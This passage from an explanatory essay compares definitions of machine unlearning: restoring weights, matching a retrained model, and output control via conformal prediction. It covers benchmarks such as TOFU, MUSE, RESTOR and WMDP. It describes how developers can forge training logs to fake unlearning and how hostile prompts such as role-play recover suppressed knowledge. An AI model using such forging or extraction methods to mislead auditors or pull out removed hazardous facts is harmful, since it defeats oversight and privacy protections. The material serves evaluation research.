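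With a second design, the vision transformer, the method whose weights were closest to the retrained network's differed from that network by 18 points on the removed person. Two other methods, with weights about twice and two and a half times as far away, had no gap. These are small experiments on faces, and they measure distance to one retrained network rather than to a distribution, but they are enough to show that weight distance can't generally replace testing behaviour.

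A defender of restoration can reasonably reply that two models can agree on every input and still differ in ways that matter later. If the two versions of $f(x)=abx$ are trained further, a small step of gradient descent changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2+b^2$. That is 13 for the first version and 37 for the second, so the second learns almost three times as fast from the same example. An attacker who intends to retrain a stolen model might care about this difference. Swapping hidden units has no such effect, because under ordinary gradient descent the original and swapped models stay identical apart from the swap. The symmetries therefore show that requiring restored weights is stricter than necessary, but some of what it requires beyond matching outputs may be useful.

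### The forging argument

Thudi and colleagues argue that a model's weights cannot show whether it has unlearned particular data, because training with that data and training without it can produce the same weights.

Their argument uses a training log, which lists the checkpoints, the batch of examples behind each step and the settings. An auditor can load a checkpoint, repeat the next step on the listed batch and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Because different hardware rounds differently, the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, up to some tolerance $\varepsilon$. The argument then runs as follows:

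1. A step of training depends on a batch only through the average of its examples' gradients.
2. Two different batches can have nearly the same average. In a one-weight model that moves towards the mean of each batch, the batch 12 and 8 has exactly the same effect as the batch 9 and 11.
3. A developer who has to delete the 12 can therefore go through the log and replace every batch that contains it with one that doesn't but has nearly the same effect.
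4. The checkpoints stay as they are, and every step still passes the audit.
5. The final weights now have a valid history with the 12 and another without it. If unlearning means having weights that training without the data could produce, the developer has unlearned by doing nothing.

Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a Lego castle with borrowed bricks. When a friend wants a brick back, you can leave the castle alone and hand over an identical brick that another friend lent you.

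They also prove that large batches make forging easier. Suppose the update from one example varies around its average $\mu$ with total variance $\sigma^2$. For the average update $\bar g$ of a batch of $b$ randomly chosen examples,

$$\Pr(\|\bar g-\mu\|\ge\varepsilon)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, at most one batch in ten differs from the average $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ or more when batches contain 1,000 examples, and at most one in a hundred when they contain 10,000. Two batches that are both within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so in the limit of large batches almost any batch can replace any other.

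To test this, they trained the small network LeNet5 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When a recorded step's batch contained a chosen example, they drew many random batches without that example and kept the one that best reproduced the step. With batches of 1,000, the discrepancy was about $10^{-6}$. It stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data. They present these as initial results and do not claim to defeat every possible audit.

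They conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm. A developer can claim to have run a procedure that removes the data's effect, and can let an outsider check that it ran, but cannot use the weights as proof. They recommend cryptographic methods that verify a computation. These would not be enough alone, because a developer could find the substitute batches first and then actually train on them, so an auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

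The argument refutes the idea that weights count as unlearned whenever some training run without the data could have produced them. It is weaker against exact unlearning, which fixes a training procedure that draws batches at random, whereas the forger searches through many batches for one that fits. Thudi and colleagues answer that one could adjust how often each batch is drawn until the two distributions match. But that changes the training procedure, and a definition that specifies the procedure can exclude the change.

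The argument also doesn't show that every fact is forgeable. One handwritten digit barely affects the average of a batch of 1,000, so it is easy to replace, and leaving the model alone may even be the right response. If a model could learn something from only one page, that page should be harder to replace at the steps where the model learned it.

### How hard forging is in practice

The published replies mostly concern the tolerance. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which no other set of training examples could have produced a recorded step exactly. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently on a real checkpoint. They held at every checkpoint tested, including some that Thudi and colleagues' method would have classed as forgeable. Baluta's thesis lists 55 of these checkpoints, from three small image networks.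 Exact matches should be rare because a network has far more weights than a batch has examples, and if no example's gradient is a weighted sum of the others', only one selection of examples gives a particular average gradient.

Baluta and colleagues say the auditor should accept no discrepancy, since a computer with the same seed, software and hardware should repeat a calculation exactly. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, think this is often unrealistic because the auditor may not have the original hardware. They instead asked whether the discrepancies from forged steps could be mistaken for ordinary rounding errors.

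Suliman and colleagues recorded training runs for four small models, including a transformer with about 658,000 weights, and recomputed every step ten times. At standard precision, the discrepancies from honest recomputation never exceeded about $10^{-6}$, and for a LeNet network on MNIST they were nearer $10^{-8}$. The error of $10^{-6}$ that had made forging look practical is about 100 times the LeNet figure. When the researchers ran the published attacks and replaced whole batches, the errors were at least 10,000 times the honest discrepancies at standard precision, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise number format.

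Replacing a single example was easier but unreliable. Depending on the example and the stage of training, the error ranged from about the size of the noise to nearly 100,000 times as large. It was smallest when the model already predicted the example well, because the example then contributed little to the step, and largest when the model still had much to learn from it, as it often does early in training. A forger has to replace an example every time it appears, so the early steps are likely to reveal the forgery.

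An auditor still has to choose the tolerance well. In one of their comparisons, steps recorded on one type of graphics processor and recomputed on another differed by about $10^{-6}$. An auditor who set the tolerance from the $10^{-8}$ measured on a single machine would reject an honest developer, while one who loosened it would make forging easier. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, still lists forging as a serious threat and reports that forged logs reliably pass at a tolerance of $10^{-3}$. That is true but not very worrying, because this tolerance is about 100,000 times the noise that Suliman and colleagues measured for LeNet.

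A forger could also look for substitute examples outside the existing training data. Suliman and colleagues prove that for ordinary fully connected networks and batches of one example, no two different examples give the same gradient. For larger batches there can be infinitely many exact substitutes, and they constructed some with errors of around $10^{-7}$, but these contained arbitrary numbers rather than legitimate pixel values. They conjecture, without proof, that finding a substitute made of real images may be computationally infeasible.

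Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, bound how common suitable substitutes are. They show that, under mild assumptions, the volume of $d$-dimensional data points whose gradients match a target within $\varepsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $r < d$ depends on the model. If $d-r$ is 20, reducing $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of its value reduces the bound by a factor of ten billion. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor might notice by comparing it with the rest. However, the result applies to points in a continuous space, and it is not obvious how it carries over to text, which consists of discrete tokens.

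*zkUnlearner* (2025) is designed to prevent forging directly. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation took place without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known ways of choosing substitute batches.

On present evidence, a careful auditor with a full training log would catch the known forgeries, at least for small models. This answers the practical worry about fraud, but the main point of Thudi and colleagues still holds, because these defences all need the log or control over the training process, and none can be used to determine a model's history from its final weights. For a large language model the log would be enormous, and Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that recomputing every step may be impossible.

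The algorithmic definition also has the odd consequence that two developers could hold identical files and only one would have unlearned anything, because that one retrained without the forbidden data and the other trained on it. That may be the right way to judge a data request, since a regulator can reasonably care what a company did with somebody's records. But it doesn't help Marlowe if she wants people to stop finding out where she was born, because anyone who obtains either file can learn the same things.

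## The view that unlearning should match a model never trained on the data

Retrain equivalence is a standard based on behaviour. A model meets it, whatever its weights, if its predictions are close enough to those of a model retrained without the data. If two developers have identical weight files, their models behave identically, so both meet the standard or neither does.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the gap as the average squared difference between the two models' predictions over a test set:

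$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\|_2^2$$

Here $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model, $\theta_r$ the retrained model, and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the test inputs. The unlearned model passes if $d$ is no larger than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the retrained model completes "The birthplace of Edda Marlowe is" with Ghent at a probability of 0.2, Bruges at 0.3 and Antwerp at 0.5, and an unlearned model gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The squared differences add up to 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. For the original model, which gives Ghent a probability of 1, they add up to 0.98. But if this prompt is one of 1,000 in the test set and the original and retrained models give the same probabilities on all the others, the original model's average is only 0.00098. With a tolerance of 0.001, it would pass without having unlearned anything.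 The test set therefore has to concentrate on what the model learned from the forget set, and the formula doesn't specify how to choose such a test set.

### Which methods deserve the name

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for exact unlearning and its approximations. They count matching a retrained model's behaviour as one such approximation, and they accept any reasonable measure of distance from the retrained model.

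Their main argument is that a forget set settles what should go, while other requests leave somebody to decide. If a model must forget how to make bombs, should it also lose the chemistry behind them? If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels or the films based on them. The training data can't answer these questions, so the developer needs a policy. Yoon and colleagues sort the work that pursues such policies by its main aim:

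- Suppression lowers the probability of chosen outputs. They put gradient ascent and NPO here.
- Obfuscation makes the model confused or uninformative on a topic, for example by distorting its activations, as RMU does.
- Editing replaces one answer with another.
- Refusal trains the model to say that it doesn't know or won't answer.
- Inference-time intervention leaves the weights alone and uses filters, extra instructions or changes to the token probabilities while the model is running.

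Yoon and colleagues regard all of this as useful work under the wrong name. But the way they sort methods fits awkwardly with their own definition, because they sort methods by aim and define unlearning by the resulting model. If NPO happened to produce a model that matched the retrained one, that would count as unlearning under their definition. They say only that such methods don't guarantee a match in general.

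It may be too late to give "unlearning" a single meaning. Yoon and colleagues want to use the word for what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". Yoon and colleagues would accept qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that each came with a stated guarantee and a suitable test. That would be enough to fix the problem they care about most, which is that researchers promise to delete data and then check only that the model fails to answer questions.

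### Why zero can be a bad score

Many benchmarks score an answer by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer is "Edda Marlowe was born in Ghent". A model retrained without any data about her answers "Edda Marlowe was born in Bruges", which has five of the six words, so it scores 0.83. A model that replies "I cannot discuss private individuals" scores 0, and so does one that produces gibberish. If a lower score counts as better forgetting, the retrained model ranks below both, even if the model that refuses still has "Ghent" in its weights.

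Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. On 20 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random gets about five right on average, and gets all 20 wrong only about once in 315 attempts. A model that scores zero has therefore probably kept the right answers and learned to avoid them, and a user could find them by asking each question repeatedly and noting which option it never picks.

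In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the model Llama-2-7B on questions about invented authors before and after training it on the answers. Its score rose from 0.36 to 0.98, so a model that had perfectly forgotten the authors should score somewhere near 0.36.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one model on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter books with pages from a fan wiki, then retrained each without the withdrawn material. On a scale of 0 to 100, the retrained models scored 33.1 on questions about the withdrawn news and 28.9 on questions about the books. Gradient ascent and NPO, each without a retain term, reduced both scores to 0, but they also reduced the scores on retained material to 0, where the retrained models scored 55.0 and 74.5.

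MUSE mixes two standards. It says that an unlearned model should ideally score about the same as a retrained one on any measure. But it also requires the unlearned model to be unable to answer questions about the forget set, and it counts a score of 0 as a success. Its own retrained models would fail this requirement. It applies the same rule to verbatim copying. The other criteria cover performance on retained material, larger forget sets, repeated requests and privacy.

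Only the privacy score directly measures distance from the retrained model. It uses a membership inference attack and a number called the AUC, which describes how well the attack separates forget-set texts from similar texts that the model never saw. At 0.5 it can't separate them. In MUSE, a value near 0 means that the forget set still looks familiar to the model, and a value near 1 means that it looks abnormally strange. The score is

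$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

On the news articles, the original model scored −99.8%. Gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text overshot to 108%, so the attack could pick out the withdrawn articles because the model assigned them too low a probability. Replacing that training with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on retained text gave −96%, hardly better than the original model. Plain gradient ascent came closest to zero, at 5.2%, presumably because a collapsed model assigns every article a similarly low probability, so none of these scores can safely be interpreted alone.

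### Testing against a retrained model

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU so that retraining would take little compute. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and trained existing language models on them. Retraining means repeating only this short last stage, without the data on the 2, 10 or 20 authors to be forgotten.

For each question about a forgotten author, they calculate a truth ratio:

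$$R=\frac{(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5)/5}{s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the model's probability for a paraphrase of the correct answer, adjusted for length, and $s_1$ to $s_5$ are its adjusted probabilities for five wrong answers in the same form. The adjustment takes the $n$th root of the probability of an answer with $n$ tokens. For example, one question is what Carmen Montenegro mostly writes. The paraphrase is that her primary genre is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is that it is romance. If the adjusted probability is 0.8 for the paraphrase and averages 0.2 for the wrong answers, the ratio is 0.25 and the model has evidently learned the answer. If both are 0.4, the ratio is 1 and the model does not favour the correct answer over the wrong ones.

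Maini and colleagues then compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's, using a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of one model's ratios are below 0.5, but only 20% of the other's, the gap is at least 0.4. The test converts the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. They call the p-value "forget quality" and use 0.05 as the usual threshold. They compare ratios rather than raw probabilities because two models retrained with different random seeds can give the same answer quite different probabilities.

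A model trained on everything had a p-value of about $2\times10^{-19}$ on the questions about 20 authors. None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when forgetting two authors. Some methods reached it when forgetting more authors, but the resulting models were unusable.

A high p-value only means the test found no clear difference. With the 40 questions about two authors, a gap must reach about 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. An unlearned model with a gap of 0.2 would pass the smaller test and fail the larger one. The test also pools the questions, so a model could have the right mixture of ratios but for the wrong authors.

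Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found that forget quality can improve greatly while the model still recites the answers. They used gradient ascent to try to make Llama 3.1 8B forget two authors. Forget quality, which they report as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, rose from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is perfect. Asked about the parents of one of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the model still replied word for word that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. TOFU scores a paraphrase of the answer, and unlearning had made the paraphrases less likely but not the original wording. When Cho and colleagues scored the original wording instead, forget quality fell to −31.05. It would be a mistake to treat the improvement to −5.03 as partial forgetting, since that score is still a p-value of about one in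 100,000, which fails TOFU's test.

Their alternative, FADE, doesn't use fixed reference answers. They draw 100 answers to each question from both models and check how probable each model finds the other's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

$p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models give to an answer $x$. The sum is zero if the models agree exactly. Retrained models also differ slightly from one another, so Cho and colleagues took the FADE between models retrained with different seeds as the practical target. None of the five methods they tested on TOFU came close to it. FADE grew as unlearning went on with gradient ascent, and also with a version of it that trains on retained data as well.

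One question is what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living. Three retrained models, none of them trained on text about him, gave similar answers, with probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18% for "a respected dermatologist in Taipei". After NPO, the probability of that answer was about one in ten trillion, and the model produced rambling text about hairdressers and electricians. The inverted hinge loss method had reached nearly perfect forget quality when forgetting 20 authors, but its answer to this question was the word "the" repeated over and over.

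Odd behaviour of this kind can also reveal what somebody removed. Cho and colleagues prompted image generators that had never been trained on Van Gogh's work for a picture in his style, and got a consistent but wrong style. Two unlearning methods instead produced pictures with hardly any style. A classifier detected almost no Van Gogh style in them, but their FADE rose from 108 before unlearning to 209 and 328. Someone who noticed that the style vanished only for Van Gogh could guess that his work had been the target.

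### Invented answers

The retrained models had made up a profession for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, and a company may not want its chatbot to do that. An invented criminal record might harm Marlowe, though a wrong birthplace would do little damage. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning is meant to remove the influence of data, not to guarantee truthful answers. Losing information makes a model more likely to guess wrong, and the retrained model would make wrong guesses too.

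A better reply is that developers usually train chatbots further after the initial training on text, and the retrained model would go through this stage too. It can include training a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. If that worked, the retrained model would give this answer when asked where Marlowe was born, as it would for any other obscure potter, and a matching unlearned model would do the same. The objection is then really to training that encourages guessing. A company that wants its model to refuse questions about Marlowe in particular can add that rule after unlearning, but the refusal would mark her as someone who had asked to be removed.

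### A match without changing the weights

Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, report passing TOFU's test, with a p-value above 0.05, while keeping all the original weights. They attach small extra networks to the last four layers of a model. The networks read the activations and reduce some of them when the text concerns a forgotten author. On average, they multiplied the chosen activations by 0.01 to 0.06 on forget-set text and by 0.79 to 0.85 on retained text.

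The method kept more general ability than competing methods. When forgetting 20 authors, NPO reached a forgetting score of 0.97 on one model but a usefulness score of zero, which Prenkaj and colleagues rightly call a broken model reported as a success. Their own forgetting score has a similar flaw. It is 1 minus ROUGE, and it reached 0.98 on Qwen 2.5 7B when forgetting two authors, so the answers shared almost no wording with the correct ones. By comparison, Llama-2-7B's answers had an overlap of 0.36 before it was trained on the authors. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the answers don't look much like guesses from a model never trained on the data, even though the truth ratios pass.

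Prenkaj and colleagues also conclude that the knowledge is gone, because hostile prompts rarely brought it out in a separate test on famous people. But anyone with a copy of the model can detach the extra networks and recover the original. That possibility doesn't violate a purely behavioural standard, which covers only what the assembled system does and, taken literally, doesn't require the original weights to change at all.

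### Getting earlier knowledge back

If the forget set contained falsehoods, a model never trained on it might have given the right answers. To match that model, unlearning would have to restore those answers as well as remove the false ones. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) call this restorative unlearning in *RESTOR*, although they compare the models' answers rather than their weights.

Rezaei and colleagues collected 1,051 facts about 50 people, such as places of birth and awards, and found that Llama-3 8B got 65.8% of them right. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person. Some versions also included up to 25 unrelated true facts. After further training, the model's accuracy fell to 61.5% when the passages contained only the falsehoods and to 44.5% when they included the largest number of unrelated facts. The researchers didn't expect the unrelated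 facts to make the corruption worse.

They gave each unlearning method the corrupting passages and some general web text, but no source of the correct facts. They then asked each question three times and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether most of the answers were right. For facts that the model had known before the corruption and got wrong after it, the outcomes with 20 unrelated facts per passage were:

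| Method | Correct answer returned | New wrong answer | False answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| KL divergence | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from those of the corrupted model. Gradient ascent mostly replaced false answers with other wrong ones. A benchmark that only checked whether the false answer was gone would still score it at 88%, close to NPO's 94%. Gradient ascent also lost about a third of the correct answers that had survived the corruption, while NPO lost under 4%. With the most heavily padded passages, NPO raised overall accuracy from 44.5% to 63.9%, close to the original 65.8%, and gradient ascent lowered it to 38.0%.

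NPO had no correct facts to learn from, so the corrupted model must still have held them. The falsehoods seem to have blocked the old answers without destroying them, which is one of the possibilities Loftus described for the witness who misremembers a traffic light. This may also explain why NPO did so much worse in Cho and colleagues' tests. In RESTOR, the model can return to an older answer once the false one becomes unlikely. A model that forgets an invented author has no older answer, so it has to spread its probability over plausible guesses. The tests also differ, since RESTOR only checks whether answers are right, while FADE compares all the probabilities.

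The answers the model recovered were mostly of kinds it had been good at, such as citizenship. It usually didn't recover causes of death or awards. Accuracy after the KL method rose from 42% to 58% when Rezaei and colleagues removed the unrelated facts from the material used for unlearning. They confined corruption and unlearning to the same small set of added weights, which may have made the damage easier to undo than it would be in practice.

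Rezaei and colleagues also tested a messier kind of corruption. They replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five people from their list, so that the model read many unrelated stories about each person. Accuracy on these people fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the three methods raised it above 33%.

### When nobody can retrain

TOFU, MUSE and RESTOR can all supply a reference model because the unwanted data came in a short final stage of training. If the data were part of a large model's original training, producing a reference would take far too much computing. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) therefore don't use one in *RWKU*. Their benchmark asks a model to forget 200 famous people, given only each person's name and a short description. They argue that finding every document behind a fact about a celebrity would be extremely difficult. They suggest having the model write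 its own texts about the person and unlearning those.

RWKU includes 13,131 test items about the targets, more than half of them hostile prompts such as role-play and reversed questions. Another 11,379 items test whether the model still knows closely related facts. Hostile prompts and fill-in-the-blank sentences brought out facts that plain questions no longer did, so the benchmark is useful for finding suppressed knowledge. But it always counts lower scores on the targets as better, and it cannot show whether a method has pushed them below those of a model that never learned the facts. Yoon and colleagues therefore class it as a test of suppression.

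WMDP, Li and colleagues' benchmark of dangerous knowledge, has no retrained reference model either. Its questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. *TULIP* (2026), which describes a recent unlearning method, treats accuracy near that level as success. That is a better target than zero, but a model retrained without the withdrawn biology papers would probably still beat chance by using its general knowledge of biology.

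Yoon and colleagues respond to the complaint that nobody can afford to retrain by arguing that a goal doesn't change just because it is hard to reach. They suggest stand-ins for full retraining, such as repeating only the relevant stage of training, running the comparison on a smaller model, or using the last checkpoint from before the unwanted data. They say papers should state which stand-in they used, and papers without one should claim only to control outputs. In the slides for their talk, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), they also concede that nobody can directly check whether an unlearned model is indistinguishable from one never trained on the data.

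This is fair as a rule about what researchers may claim, but it gives a company a weak basis for telling Marlowe that her data are gone. A smaller model may never have memorised her pages, so removing them would change little. An old checkpoint also lacks everything the model learned afterwards. Yu and colleagues add that when training happens in stages, methods that use only the forget set's gradients can't be relied on to reach the retrained model's behaviour (discussed in a later section).

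### When the retained data contain the fact

A retrained model may still reproduce a fact from the removed data because other documents mention it. In MUSE's test on the Harry Potter books, the retain set includes the fan wiki. Some of the retrained model's 28.9 points may therefore come from the wiki rather than from chance matches in wording, and a method that drives the score to zero may be deleting information that was meant to be kept.

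Yoon and colleagues accept that if the retain set contains the information, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to give it. This is a strength for data requests. If a newspaper withdraws its report of an election, the model should still be able to name the winner, because hundreds of other newspapers printed the result. Comparing with a retrained model settles how much each source contributed, so nobody has to list the permitted facts.

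When the request is to remove a fact, this is a serious defect, because a model can match the retrained one perfectly and still output "Ghent" if somebody overlooked a single page about Marlowe. The defect is more serious when the knowledge is dangerous. If somebody could still use a model trained without the papers that Li and colleagues collected to help make a biological weapon, matching that model would not make the original safer.

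## The view that controlling the outputs is enough

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that statistical guarantees about a model's outputs should define unlearning, with no reference to a retrained model. Such a guarantee might certify that the model gives out somebody's private information at most 1% of the time. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is certified in this way not to reveal private facts about them over one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts.

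### What closeness to a retrained model guarantees

Their case includes two points from the dispute over restoration: small changes in weights can cause large changes in behaviour, and a developer can forge a training record. To test the first point, Alkhatib and colleagues flipped the signs of some randomly chosen weights in the first layer of five image classifiers. This changed each model's weights as a whole by less than 2%, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points.

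The experiment is a good argument against measuring unlearning by the distance between weights. Alkhatib and colleagues also use it against exact unlearning and its $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ relaxation, but there it fails, because those standards already ensure that unlearned and retrained models get similar results on any test. They don't, however, ensure that the retrained models themselves behave well.

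The argument is stronger for outputs that unlearning would not prevent. The image generator CommonCanvas trained only on openly licensed photographs, yet it drew a recognisable SpongeBob SquarePants when Alkhatib and colleagues asked for one, probably because some of those photographs show features of the character. The character's owner would have nothing to ask the developer to unlearn, and the model would go on producing the pictures.

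Their other language-model example is weaker. A version of Llama 2 that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter novels answered "Quaffle" when they asked it to name a sport played on broomsticks. Nobody had retrained that model without the books, so the example shows that an unlearning method failed, but it isn't evidence against using a retrained model as the standard for forgetting.

*Conformal Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay, 2025) compares an image classifier with one retrained without the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set was 84% for the original model and 33% for the retrained one. But when each model could give a set of likely labels instead of one, the share of images whose true label was missing from the set only rose from 6% to 8%. The paper calls this "fake conformal unlearning". In one of its tests, the sets held about 20 of the 100 possible labels.

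"Fake" is too harsh if the request was only to remove some photographs of peacocks, since the model can still learn the label from the remaining ones. Recognising peacocks afterwards is a failure only if somebody wanted the model to stop doing so. *Conformal Unlearning* accepts that approximating a retrained model is suitable when the forget set consists of randomly chosen examples, and limits its own proposal to data with something in common, such as a class or a user.

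### Split conformal prediction

The proposed guarantee builds on conformal prediction, which turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. The version they use, split conformal prediction, works as follows with 99 calibration questions and a 10% error level:

1. The developer sets aside 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training.
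2. The developer gives each question a score that is high when the model finds the right answer unlikely. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one at position $\lceil(99+1)(1-0.1)\rceil=90$. This 90th smallest score is the threshold.
4. For a new question, the set contains every possible answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

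If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. When a model gives Ghent 0.5, Bruges 0.3, Antwerp 0.15 and Liège 0.05, the set is Ghent, Bruges and Antwerp.

The right answer to the new question also has a score, making 100 in total. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The right answer is in the set when its score is among the 90 smallest, so this happens 90% of the time, ignoring ties. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger.

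For unlearning, *Conformal Unlearning* keeps this requirement on retained material and reverses it on forgotten material. If $Y$ is the right answer and $C(X)$ the set for question $X$, then

$$\Pr_{\text{retain}}(Y\in C(X))\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad \Pr_{\text{forget}}(Y\notin C(X))\ge\beta$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.9$, the right answer must be in the set for at least 90% of retained questions and outside it for at least 90% of forgotten ones.

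The two demands can conflict. If one in five calibration questions concerns forgotten material, and the sets may miss the right answer on at most 10% of all questions, they can miss it on at most half of the forgotten ones. In general, $\beta$ can't exceed $\alpha$ divided by the share of questions that concern forgotten material.

The paper's method, EFFACE, adjusts an image classifier's weights to push the right labels out of the sets. In one test, the classifier had to forget five clusters of similar images. EFFACE used images from outside the training data. Afterwards, the right label fell outside the set for 97% of those images, but for only 58% of the clusters' original training images. For a competing method, AMN, the figures were 100% and 12%. All these percentages exclude sets of more than 50 labels. A developer who checked only the images used for unlearning would have greatly overestimated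 how much the classifier had forgotten.

### From sets of answers to any graded output

People who use a chatbot see text, not sets of labels. Alkhatib and colleagues therefore generalise the definition. A grading function scores each output, an output passes if its score reaches a threshold, and the unlearned model must satisfy

$$\Pr_{\text{retain}}(\text{pass})\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad \Pr_{\text{forget}}(\text{fail})\ge\beta$$

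In the Edda Marlowe example, the grade could measure whether an answer correctly gives the information asked for. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.99$, the model must answer at least 95% of ordinary questions correctly and may name Ghent in at most 1% of answers about her birthplace. The developer can meet both thresholds by changing the weights, adding a module or filtering the answers, so the definition accepts suppression as well as erasure.

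An outside auditor can check a claim about how often a model leaks information by asking it suitable questions, without a retrained model or a training log. If the true leak rate were 1% or more, the model would pass 300 independent random questions without a leak less than 5% of the time. The auditor could run this test in an afternoon.

Alkhatib and colleagues want the definition to cover toxicity and bias as well as privacy, but it applies the same grade to retained and forgotten questions and requires the model to fail on the forgotten ones. This makes sense if the grade measures how informative an answer is. If it measured politeness, the model would have to answer the forgotten questions rudely. Using separate grades for the two kinds of question would solve the problem.

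A 1% leak rate may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who asks 100 independent questions has a 63% chance of at least one leak. That might be tolerable if the secret is a birthplace, but if it is a step in making a weapon, one leak could be enough to cause harm.

### A guarantee for a language model

*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to language models without changing their weights. One model answers the question under instructions to reveal nothing about the target. A second model, the verifier, scores how well the answer avoids leaks. If the score is too low, the first model generates another answer using the verifier's comments.

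Conformal prediction sets the maximum number of tries. The researchers count how many tries each calibration prompt needs and, at a 10% error level, take roughly the 90th percentile as the limit. With 99 prompts, the limit would be the 90th smallest count. A new prompt from the same source then gets an acceptable answer within the limit at least 90% of the time.

They tested this with two sizes of Google's Gemma model on seven sets of questions about famous people and hazardous science. The share of acceptable answers ranged from 80.7% to 96.4%, and it was below the guaranteed 90% in seven of the fourteen cases. Most of the shortfalls were under two points. The largest was in chemistry, where they had only about 40 questions for calibration. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples they might have drawn, so the result from one small sample can fall well short of 90%.

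The guarantee also depends on the verifier. If its verdict is wrong for 10% of answers, the guaranteed share drops from 90% to 80%. When no answer passes within the limit, the procedure returns the best-scoring one, so a leak can still reach the user, and a refusal would be safer.

In another test, the method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four-option questions to 19% in biology and 14% in chemistry. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider this better than RMU. But both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they have the same problem as a score of zero, unless the model often declined to choose.

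### Questions nobody calibrated for

All these guarantees hold only if future questions resemble the calibration questions. Technically, the two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Somebody trying to extract a secret will break this condition by looking for kinds of prompts the developer didn't think of.

The damage may be small for known tricks. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried nine types of hostile prompt, such as role-play and questions in another language. Their overall limit was 12 tries, and the limits suited to each type ranged from about 6 to 15. The overall limit was slightly too low for three types. But all nine types came from the benchmark that also supplied the calibration prompts. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge the problem of adversarial probing and point to versions of conformal prediction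 that tolerate some change in the questions. Those versions need some idea of the size or form of the change, which an attacker won't provide.

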